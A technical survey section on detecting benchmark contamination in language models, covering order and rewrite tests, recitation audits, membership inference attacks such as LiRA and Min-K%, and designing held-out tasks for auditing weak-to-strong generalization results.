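One experiment measured how many copies of a test set must be in the training data for the statistical test to detect it, by pretraining a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten small test sets. For the sets that appeared once, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. For sets that appeared ten times or more, every p-value was below one in ten billion. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

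False positives occur when the order isn't arbitrary. If a file numbers its questions or groups similar ones, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability, even if it has never seen the file. Oren and colleagues suspected this for at least 14 of MMLU's test files. They used BioMedLM as a control because it was trained only on biomedical articles and can't have seen the benchmark. In their audit of public models, the only strong signal outside MMLU was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its p-value was 0.001, which is borderline given the number of tests they ran.

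*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks at a threshold of 0.001 and flagged every model except the base Gemma model. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, and grouping those questions together would make the text more predictable even if nothing had leaked. Gemma's result is some evidence against that explanation, because a predictable order should have affected Gemma too.

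The test also can't detect paraphrases, source documents, single questions quoted on a forum, or a file that someone shuffled before it entered the training data. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a student's training data is uncontaminated.

### Scores on rewritten questions

An auditor who can see only a model's answers can reword the test questions and check whether the score falls. The raw change in score is a poor measure of memorization, because rewording also changes how hard the questions are, and by different amounts for different models. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rephrase questions from 2WikiMQA, which asks models to combine facts from several documents. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 33 points, while Claude 3 Haiku's rose by 10 and Phi-4's rose by 17. Phi-4 had presumably not memorized the new wording, so memorization is unlikely to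 explain its gain.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for difficulty with a group of reference models. The auditor tests all of them on the original benchmark and on the rewritten one, then fits a curve $H$ that predicts the original score from the rewritten score. For a suspect model $M$, the estimated inflation is

$$\delta = S_{\text{original}}(M) - H\big(S_{\text{rewritten}}(M)\big)$$

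In their example, a model scores 60% on the rewritten benchmark, and the curve predicts 37% on the harder original. Its actual score is 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the two raw scores would give only 12. The null hypothesis is that the inflation, $\delta$, is zero or less. Resampling both the questions and the reference models shows how easily chance could produce the observed value.

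The meaning of a drop in score depends on which questions replace the originals. A drop on rephrased questions suggests memorized wording. A drop only on newly written questions of the same type suggests that the model learned the original questions well enough to recognize them when reworded. If the score drops only on another benchmark for the same skill, the model may have learned the original benchmark's style, though ordinary differences between benchmarks can also cause this. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. It detected 89% of the models that should have failed on rephrased questions and 98% of those that should have failed on new ones.

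A contaminated reference group makes the test less sensitive, because inflated scores then become part of the baseline. More serious false negatives occur when memorization still raises scores after the questions are rewritten. In a controlled experiment for *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a collection of competition problems. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers lowered the contaminated models' scores to the level of clean models, so the rewrite test would have worked very well here. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters. The larger models that Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned also improved on questions they had never seen, and a rewrite test could easily count that improvement as ability.

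### Recitation and the effect of context

A model that writes out test questions that are not in its prompt provides much more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives base models a few solved examples and one test question, then lets them keep writing after the answer. It counts another test question as leaked only if the output contains it in full, with its options and correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. It went through HumanEval in order and even copied a typo, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, 0% and 0.8%, respectively.

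This test has no formal null hypothesis, but the chance of producing a whole programming problem and its reference solution by accident is negligible. It can give false positives on benchmarks with repetitive items. All four models appeared to recite 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model shown one sentence can often write the other. False negatives are probably much more common. A model may recognize a question and recall its answer without reciting the question, and the strict matching rule excludes every paraphrase.

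Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe a more sensitive audit that also needs only the model's output. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a text and asks for the next token (a word or part of a word), both with and without similar texts from the same dataset in front. With an unfamiliar text, the added examples often help the model predict the next token. With a memorized text, they tend to interfere. The score is the share of changes that are for the worse:

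$$S = \frac{\text{correct tokens that became wrong}}{\text{all tokens that became right or wrong}}$$

In one seen document, context corrected the predictions for two tokens and made eleven others wrong, so $S$ is 11/13, or 0.85. In an unseen document, it corrected ten and made one wrong, so $S$ is 0.09. Only about 10% of positions change, so the method queries the model at tokens that the text shares with the added examples, where changes are more common. With 100 texts, 16 positions per text and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 calls.

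On 11 open models with known training data, the score separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. For single documents, the average AUC in a related test was only 0.74. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training hardly weakened the signal, except in OLMo 7B.

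The null hypothesis is that the dataset behaves like text the model hasn't seen, but no fixed value of $S$ marks the boundary. Lau and colleagues use datasets published after the model's training as a baseline. These may also differ from the tested dataset in topic or style, which can produce false positives. The audit didn't work on commercial models. Two Claude models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. On Kimi and DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had probably seen scored close to the 2026 controls. A very capable model already predicts most tokens correctly without help, so few changes are left to count. The audit therefore works worst on the strong students that matter most to weak-to-strong research.

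### Why detection fails on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such models on half the questions of six benchmarks, then tested whether ten contamination detectors could tell the two halves apart. Most of the detectors assume that a model is more confident, or varies less, on questions it has trained on.

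Qwen2.5 7B was first contaminated during supervised fine-tuning with test questions, paired with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after clean fine-tuning. Several detectors picked up the contamination. LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, had an AUC of 89%, and a detector based on the model's loss had an AUC of about 75%.

Wang and colleagues then trained the contaminated model further with reinforcement learning on clean questions. The loss detector's AUC fell to about 61%, and after 156 training steps its performance was close to chance. Most of the score inflation remained. They put it at 7.1 points relative to a clean model that had no reinforcement learning, but their figures imply about 5 points relative to a clean model that had the same reinforcement learning.

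Wang and colleagues trace the loss of the signal to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. Forgetting doesn't explain it, since the score stayed high. With clipping, the probabilities the model gave to its answers on seen and unseen questions moved closer together. When they removed clipping, the loss detector's AUC fell by only about two points.

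Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. After training on worked reasoning for half of the questions, a finished 8B reasoning model improved from 48% to 60%. Across four such models, LiRA averaged an AUC of about 60%, and most other detectors were closer to 50%. The models also became more confident on the unseen half of the questions, by a similar amount, so comparing the halves revealed little. Part of the inflation at this stage is therefore generalization, at least to questions of the same kind.

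A reasoning model may still reveal that it has seen a test by stating content it recalls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an earlier audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agent model, on tasks whose grading rules are hidden. K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, and the older Kimi K3 did so in one. One task was to write a chorale in the style of Bach, and K3.1 Pro listed as instructions the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Choir ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model may have guessed them, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing.

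These results matter less for base-model students like OpenAI's, which had no such training, than for released reasoning models used as the strong student. If a probability-based detector finds no contamination in a reasoning model, that is very weak evidence that the model never saw the test questions.

### Presence and effect

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show how much it changed the score. Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained small models on data that included copies of the MATH test set. Models trained with ten or fewer copies scored about as well as models trained with none, although even one copy usually lowered their loss on the test set dramatically. Accuracy jumped at around 100 copies, which would be about 2% of the largest model's pretraining text.

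*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tries to correct scores by counting every leaked item as wrong. Under this "Anti-Hack" score, ERNIE drops from first to last among four models, and its OpenBookQA score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%. But only 14.6% of OpenBookQA items had not leaked, so that was the highest possible score. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered 97% of those items correctly. On GSM8K, it got about 92% of the leaked items right and 86% of the others. Some of the others may also have leaked without being recited, so these comparisons could understate the effect of leakage. The Anti-Hack score is only a lower bound, since it counts leaked items as wrong even if the model could have solved them without the leak.

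Another weakness of comparing leaked items with the rest is that the two groups may differ in difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-equivalents in the training data. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by randomly choosing, within balanced groups, which items a model sees, and then measuring each item with and without exposure.

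Each of Singh's 2,048 tasks asks for a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model chooses among four values, and a program runs the result to see whether it is correct. Nothing in the task indicates the right value. It depends on a made-up key, so a model that hasn't seen the key's value can only guess. Singh trained two adapters for each model and type of task, and each received the answers to the half of the tasks that the other did not. The effect of exposure is

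$$\tau = \text{average over tasks of (accuracy of the exposed adapter} - \text{accuracy of the other adapter)}$$

Since both accuracies come from the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out.

| Model and task type | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect in points | Effect on paraphrased tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 | +7.5 |
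| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 | +10.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 | +4.1 |

All four effects are clearly different from zero. The last column shows that rewrite tests can miss most of the inflation. For Gemma on database queries, exposure added 10.7 points on the original tasks and 10.3 on the paraphrases, so comparing the two versions would have revealed less than half a point of inflation. Renaming the tables, columns or fields greatly reduced the effect for Mistral on Python and Gemma on database queries, but hardly changed the other two. After renaming, all four effects were still between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

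The effect sizes depend heavily on Singh's settings. Singh repeated each answer 32 times in each of two formats during training, then tested with the adapters at less than half strength. Singh also measured exposure in fine-tuning, with one adapter per half, so the figures can't be used to correct for contamination from web text in pretraining. They do show that accuracy can rise by only a few points even when every item in a group is contaminated.

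Training on near-equivalents of some test questions can also affect performance on other questions. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They then fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples that included near-equivalents of half the MuSR questions at that rate, 5% of the data in total. The contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean ones on the other half. For Olmo 3, much of that gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57% to 51%. In a separate experiment, training on passages that were only similar to the test items produced no such gain, so familiarity with the topic doesn't seem to be enough.

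This complicates any split between contaminated and clean items, because near-equivalents of some questions in the training data may also raise scores on the "clean" items in the same benchmark.

### Auditing a weak-to-strong result

In a weak-to-strong experiment, contamination can affect the supervisor, the student and the ceiling by different amounts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test items are in the student's pretraining data, and the supervisor scores 60% on both these items and the clean ones. On the clean items, the student scores 68% and the ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 0.40. The overall PGR then depends on how many memorized answers the student still gives after training on weak labels.

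| Items | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clean items | 68% | 80% | 0.40 |
| 200 flagged items, if the student uses its memory | 92% | 95% | 0.91 |
| All 1,000 in that case | 72.8% | 83% | 0.56 |
| 200 flagged items, if weak labels suppress its memory | 70% | 100% | 0.25 |
| All 1,000 in that case | 68.4% | 84% | 0.35 |

The same amount of contamination can therefore raise PGR from 0.40 to 0.56 or lower it to 0.35. Overall PGR is an average of the two groups' values, weighted by each group's size and by its gap between supervisor and ceiling:

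$$\text{PGR} = \frac{n_c\,g_c\,\text{PGR}_c + n_f\,g_f\,\text{PGR}_f}{n_c\,g_c + n_f\,g_f}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $g$ is the gap, and $c$ and $f$ stand for clean and flagged. Flagged items usually have a larger gap, so each one carries more weight. In this example they are 20% of the items but 30 to 33% of the weight.

Both cases are plausible. The confidence loss should help a student keep its memorized answers, but Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models often failed to recover their hidden skill when trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning alone can also weaken memorization. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on separate MATH problems lowered the test loss of models pretrained on fewer than ten copies of the test set and raised it for those pretrained on more. A heavily contaminated ceiling model could likewise lose some of its memorized answers.

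An audit of such an experiment could go as follows:

1. Search for the questions in their original form. A search for the yes-or-no versions used in OpenAI's experiment would miss copies of the originals.
2. Check the questions the student trained on as well as the test questions. A student that remembers their correct answers can more easily work out that the labels stand for truth.
3. Flag single items with a corpus search if the training text is available, and with the recitation test if it isn't. The order and rewrite tests only give a verdict on the whole benchmark.
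4. Report the supervisor, the student, the ceiling and PGR separately for flagged and clean items, with the size of each group.
5. Test an unrelated model that can't have seen the benchmark. If it also does better on the flagged items, they are probably just easier.

A higher PGR on flagged items than on unflagged ones suggests that contamination raised the overall result. Similar PGR in both groups is less informative, because the detector may have missed leaked items or near-equivalents in the training data may have raised PGR in both groups. When every item has a near-equivalent, as in MBPP, no uncontaminated group exists to report, and the experiment needs newly generated problems.

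Evaluators should also report how the audit was done. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording the kind of contamination the auditor looked for, the access they had, how they calibrated the detector, its false positives, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. Angulo and colleagues provide a form on which "unknown" is a valid answer. For a closed model, "unknown" is often the only honest answer for individual test items, unless the auditor can judge from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text.

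## Membership inference and what its verdicts are worth

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Researchers call the methods attacks because they first developed them to find out whether a model leaks private records. The attacks don't require the developer to disclose the training data, but they are mostly too weak for an evaluator to determine whether the student met a particular test question in pretraining. Even a correct verdict doesn't show where the student's answer came from.

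### How the attacks score a text

Most attacks turn a text into one number and flag the text as a member if the number passes a threshold. The simplest number is the model's average loss per token:

$$L_M(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training on a text lowers its loss, so a low loss counts as evidence of membership. But the loss is also low on text that is easy to predict, and a capable model predicts many unseen texts well. Raw loss therefore reflects both memory and generalization, which the evaluator wants to tell apart. The other attacks try to correct for this.

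One correction subtracts the loss of a second model, called the reference model:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(x) = L_M(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

If the student's loss on a question is 2.0 and the reference model's is 2.6, the score is -0.6, which suggests that the student trained on the question. If both losses are 2.0, the question is probably just easy. The reference model should have trained on similar text but not on the question itself, which is hard to ensure because large web datasets overlap. A correction that takes less compute divides the student's loss by the size of the question after compression with zlib, a standard compression library.

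Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely:

$$S_{\text{min-}k}(x) = \frac{1}{|m_k(x)|}\sum_{t \in m_k(x)} -\log p_M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The set $m_k(x)$ contains the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, where $k$ is often 20. An unseen text usually has a few words, such as a rare name, to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text would have raised their probability.

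ReCaLL, short for relative conditional log-likelihood, puts a prefix $P$ of known non-member text in front of the candidate:

$$R(x) = \frac{\log p_M(x \mid P)}{\log p_M(x)}$$

Both logarithms are negative, so a ratio above 1 means the prefix made the text less likely. Members tend to lose more probability than non-members, so a high ratio is evidence of membership. Lau and colleagues' audit relies on a similar effect of context.

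The most expensive method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The auditor trains many reference models, half of them with the text and half without it, and fits a bell curve to the losses of each group. The score compares how well the two curves explain the loss of the model under audit:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(L_M(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(L_M(x))}$$

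A ratio above 1 favours membership. Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers grade attacks. An attack can have a decent average score without confidently identifying any member, so they argued for reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags), such as 0.1%.

### Near-chance results on the Pile

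*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five attacks, including raw loss, a reference model and Min-K%, on the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public dataset. The members came from the Pile's training part and the non-members from its held-out part.

No attack reached an AUC of 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, except on computer code from GitHub. On a sample of the whole Pile, the raw-loss attack scored 0.513 against the largest model and the reference attack scored 0.558.

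Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, a language model usually trains on its pretraining text about once, and each document is a tiny part of the total, so a single document leaves little trace. The attacks did better on models that had trained on the same data several times. Second, non-members share a lot of text with members, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In an average "unseen" Wikipedia article from the held-out part, 32.5% of the seven-word runs also appeared in the training part. For arXiv papers, the figure was 39.3%.

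They also changed a small fraction of the tokens in some members. The attacks classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. A lightly reworded test question could therefore pass as unseen, even though training on reworded questions can raise a model's score.

### High scores that came from dates

Earlier studies had reported much better results, often on a benchmark called WikiMIA. Its members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. An article about the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023, for example, can't be in the training data of a model from 2022, and a classifier that only counts words can learn to spot such articles without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that these "blind" methods can do far better than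 published attacks on the same benchmarks. Their benchmark takes members from before a fixed point in a single training run and non-members from after it, where the data come from the same source in random order.

The n-gram coverage attack shows how much the dates can matter. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues designed it for closed models that return only text (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, 2025). The attack gives the model the first half of a document, draws 50 or more continuations, and measures how much of the real second half they reproduce in matching runs of words. It reached an AUC of 0.84 against GPT-4 when separating Wikipedia articles from before 2017 from those after March 2024. On a harder test that they built from old and new versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 0.57. The dates probably don't explain the whole drop,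 because two versions of an article share a lot of text, so a model that trained on the old one would also have trained on parts of the new one.

A detector from September 2026 has a similar gap. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, adjust the loss on each token for how uncertain the model was before seeing it:

$$S(x) = \text{average of } (\ell_t - \lambda h_t)$$

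Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, $h_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction (high when it spreads its probability over many tokens), and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The average covers only the first appearance of each token. A low loss suggests memorization where many continuations were plausible, but it is weak evidence where the model was nearly certain. The name comes from free energy in thermodynamics, which has the same form.

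On WikiMIA, the detector had an average AUC of 0.696 and identified 22.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. On Duan and colleagues' benchmark, where dates don't help separate members from non-members, the averages were 0.600 and 16.4%. GitHub code raises both of these lower averages. Against the largest Pythia model, the detector identified 66% of the GitHub members but, by Ke and colleagues' figures, an average of only about 10% in the other six domains.

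The most careful comparison so far, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-counting classifier scored 0.50 on the matched texts, no better than chance. Of the 18 attacks tested, two tied for the best average AUC, 0.68 across four OLMo 2 models. One of them was the old method of dividing a text's loss by its compressed size. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42. An auditor who compares an old benchmark with newly written questions could introduce a similar mismatch without noticing.

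Shi and colleagues also found that curated mathematics, such as the GSM8K problems, was much easier to detect than other kinds of text. Membership inference may therefore work better for auditing a mathematics benchmark than it does on average.

### What the strongest attacks can do

The results may have been weak because researchers had used weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on subsets of a large web dataset, and used 128 reference models in each attack.

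When the target model had trained for one pass over a standard amount of data for its size, LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend from small models to large ones. Repeating the same data for ten passes raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797.

For many member texts, LiRA's chance of identifying them as members was close to 50%, so a different random seed could reverse the verdict. Even among the 1,000 texts LiRA scored as most likely to be members, 287 were not.

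Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to a controlled trial. The developer of OLMo 2 1B had published its training data and their order. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then repeated an official training stage of 50 billion tokens, with the inserted documents replacing about 0.1% of the text. The official model had trained on the same data apart from the replaced text, so it served as an almost perfect reference, better than any an outside auditor would have.

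For documents that the model saw once, comparison with this twin gave an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised that share to 31.4%. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Detection improved when a document appeared more often, and for arXiv papers the attack began to catch most members between four and eight exposures.

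Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the developer's full post-training, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect on the inserted documents remained. This is compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning can hide contamination from detectors. The comparison worked because the twin had gone through the same post-training, and an auditor of a released model rarely has one.

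### Pooling many texts

Weak evidence from single texts can be combined into stronger evidence. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) splits documents into passages, computes ten standard scores for each passage, and combines the scores with a formula fitted to known members and non-members. It then compares the whole set of passages with a set of known non-members. The table gives the AUC for Pythia 6.9B.

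| Unit of text | arXiv | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

The Hacker News figure for collections is very uncertain, with a reported spread of 0.34. In the sentence row, the attack did no better than guessing. This row matters most for weak-to-strong experiments because many benchmark questions are about as long as a sentence.

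Pooling needs far fewer documents when the reference model is good. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs with their twin as the reference to have an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a model that had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with a published checkpoint from before the training stage.

An auditor can use pooling to check whether a whole benchmark leaked, as tests for benchmark-level contamination do, but not to identify which questions the student saw. Pooling also requires a set of non-members that differ from the benchmark only in membership, and few benchmarks come with one.

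### Can an attack prove that a model trained on a text?

Publishers and authors who sue AI developers would like to use these attacks as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on your data, argue that they can't. A convincing accusation requires a known false-positive rate, which is the chance that the attack would have flagged this text if the model had never trained on it:

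$$\text{FPR} = \Pr[\text{attack flags } x \mid \text{model trained without } x]$$

To estimate it, someone would have to train the model repeatedly without the text. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't know its full training data or exact training procedure, and the cost would be enormous.

Auditors usually measure how often the attack flags other texts that are known non-members. These texts often differ from the target in date or style, as in WikiMIA, but even perfectly matched texts don't give the false-positive rate for the target itself. Zhang and colleagues imagine an unseen text that gets a low loss in half of all training runs by luck, while every other unseen text always gets a high loss. An attack that flags low loss would have a 50% false-positive rate on that text, but testing the attack on the other texts would give an estimate of zero.

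Another approach compares a published text with alternatives that the author could equally well have published. In one example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer removes every excerpt of her books from the training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", another name on the list, in the text of the first book, because it has trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. The comparison would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the book.

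Zhang and colleagues accept canaries, watermarks and the word-for-word reproduction of long passages as evidence that a model was trained on a text. A canary is a random string that an author adds to a text before publishing it. The auditor later ranks the model's loss on the real canary among its losses on all $N$ strings that the author could have picked. If the model never saw the canary, the chance that its loss is among the $k$ lowest of the $N$ losses is at most $k/N$. A hidden nine-digit number in a benchmark file would allow this test, but a positive result would show only that the file was in the training data, not that the model had learned any particular answer.

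Other researchers have tried to guarantee limits on error. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims to select a set of training texts while limiting the risk of false identifications. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) has a similar aim and scores each text by how well it fits a population of non-members. The second method still needs non-members that resemble the texts being tested, so the problem of finding them remains.

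When a developer of an open model publishes its data and training recipe, an auditor with enough computing power can approximate the missing comparison by training a reference model. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the reference model with a different data order recovered 92% of the exact twin's advantage over chance. Zhang and colleagues' objection remains strong for closed models.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. Such a false accusation would discredit an auditor in a lawsuit, but it could be a useful warning to an evaluator of a weak-to-strong result, because a student that trained on a close variant of a test question had some of the advantage of training on the question itself. The evaluator needs to know how likely a flagged question is to be a member, but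 doesn't need proof.

### What a flag is worth when few questions leaked

That probability depends on how common members are. If a share $\pi$ of the test items are members, and the attack has true-positive rate $T$ and false-positive rate $F$, then

$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 10% of a 1,000-item test set are members, an attack that flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members will flag 5 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members. A flagged item then has a 5/14 (about 0.36) probability of being a member, so most flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 1%.

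Of the 986 unflagged items, 95 (9.6%) are members. Before the test, any given item had a 10% chance of being a member, so a negative verdict gives the evaluator almost no information.

The table repeats the calculation with some of the published rates, again assuming that 10% of the items are members.

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flagged item is a member | Unflagged item is a member |
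|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5% | 1% | 36% | 9.6% |
| Free-energy detector, largest Pythia model, without GitHub | 10% | 5% | 18% | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2 with exact twin, single threshold | 3.8% | 1% | 30% | 9.7% |
| OLMo 2 with exact twin, refined score and separate thresholds | 31.4% | 1% | 78% | 7.1% |

Only the last attack is usually right when it flags something as a member, and it requires a twin model that an auditor won't have. Even with that model, it misses more than two thirds of the members.

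These attacks are therefore a poor way to split items into flagged and clean groups when computing separate PGR values. In the example, 9 of the 14 flagged items are clean, nearly all leaked items are in the unflagged group, and 14 items are too few for a reliable PGR.

The assumption of 10% may also be unrealistic, because benchmarks often leak as whole files, making nearly every item a member or nearly none. Pooled evidence about the file would then be more informative than hundreds of separate verdicts.

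### Membership is not knowledge

An attack that made no errors would still establish only whether a text was in the training data, and a model can train on a text without learning it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members among their highest-scoring texts, using the first 50 tokens of each as a prompt. Even for the text that was easiest to extract, an auditor would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the next 50 tokens.

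Models also forget documents they were trained on. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted during roughly the first sixth of the training stage kept at most about 21% of their measured peak effect by the end. A student that answers a leaked question correctly may therefore have worked out the answer or learned the rule from the supervisor's labels, rather than recalled it.

A model can also learn the content of a text it never saw, as in the Harry Potter example. Banaei and colleagues measured a related effect. After the modified training stage, the model gave arXiv papers that had not been inserted about 4% more probability per token than its twin did. Inserting a paper added only about 2% more. Most of the improvement on an inserted paper therefore came from other changes to the training, probably the extra papers of the same kind.

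If SciQ's yogurt question was not in the training data, a perfect attack would classify it as a non-member even if the student had been trained on the textbook paragraph that answers it. The evaluator could test the paragraph too, but can't list every text from which the student might have learned the answer.

Even a reliable negative verdict therefore doesn't establish generalization beyond the supervisor. Establishing it requires questions whose answers were not in any text the student could have been trained on.

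## Building tasks the student cannot have met

An evaluator who can't find out what a student trained on can build a held-out task, whose questions and answers can't have been in the training data. A student that outperforms its supervisor on such a task didn't do it by recalling answers. It may still have relied on pretraining, because parts of a new task can be familiar. For example, a newly generated arithmetic problem calls for methods that every language model has trained on.

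| Kind of task | What it excludes | What it leaves in | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions published after the training cutoff | The exact question | Old answers, similar questions, the task type and its concepts | Expires for every model trained later |
| Private questions | The question, and the answer if nobody has published it | Methods, task type and concepts | Lasts until someone publishes or leaks the questions |
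| Problems generated by a program | Nearly all questions and answers, if enough different problems are possible | Task type and method | New problems cost almost nothing, but developers can train on the same type |
| Invented worlds or languages | Questions, answers, and the facts or rules behind them | General skills, such as linking two facts | New names and rules are cheap, but this kind of puzzle becomes familiar |
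| Open research problems with machine-checked answers | The answer, if the problem really is open | Known techniques and partial results | Each problem works only until its solution is published |

### New questions and private questions

Questions published after the training cutoff are the easiest to obtain. Each year's mathematics competitions, for example, supply problems that older models can't have trained on. But a competition problem may be an old one with new numbers. The evaluator also needs the cutoff for the last stage of the student's training, because developers may fine-tune a model on text newer than its pretraining data.

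Private questions can stay unseen for longer. For a test called First Proof, eleven mathematicians took ten research-level problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI a week to solve them. None had appeared on the internet, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that an unreleased model had probably solved at least five. Keeping the problems private kept their answers out of the training data, but the mathematicians' earlier papers may well have contained some of the methods needed to solve them.

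OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. An expert who can pick out the best proof adds judgement that a weak supervisor would lack. An evaluator who uses private questions should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and score all of them.

### Generated problems and invented worlds

A program can generate as many problems as needed, but they will only be new to the student if there are enough possibilities. A generator that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 100 can produce only 10,201 different sums, and a large web dataset probably contains many of them. With six such numbers and any of the four basic operations between them, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> expressions, so hardly any can have been in the training data, although the student will still know how to add and multiply.

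Inventing the facts rules out more of what the student could have met in pretraining. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles about invented people and cities in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Each puzzle lists eight facts in random order. An easy question is where a person lives. A harder one is where A's teacher lives, given that A's teacher is B and B lives in C.

Pretraining still matters a lot even though no pretraining text contains the answers. Mao and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from different points in training. After 5 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning with correct rewards left the model at 0% on the puzzles. After 462 billion tokens, the same training raised its score from 3% to about 97%. By then the model had learned enough about language, or about linking facts, to pick up the task quickly.

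Where the invented facts appear also affects what a weak-to-strong experiment tests. If they are in the prompt, as in these puzzles, a student can work out the answer without its supervisor, and the labels may only show it what to do. This design tests whether weak labels bring out a general skill. If the rule appears only in the labels, as with "blicket", the student has no prior knowledge of the rule to elicit, so the experiment tests whether it can learn a new rule from labels that contain errors.

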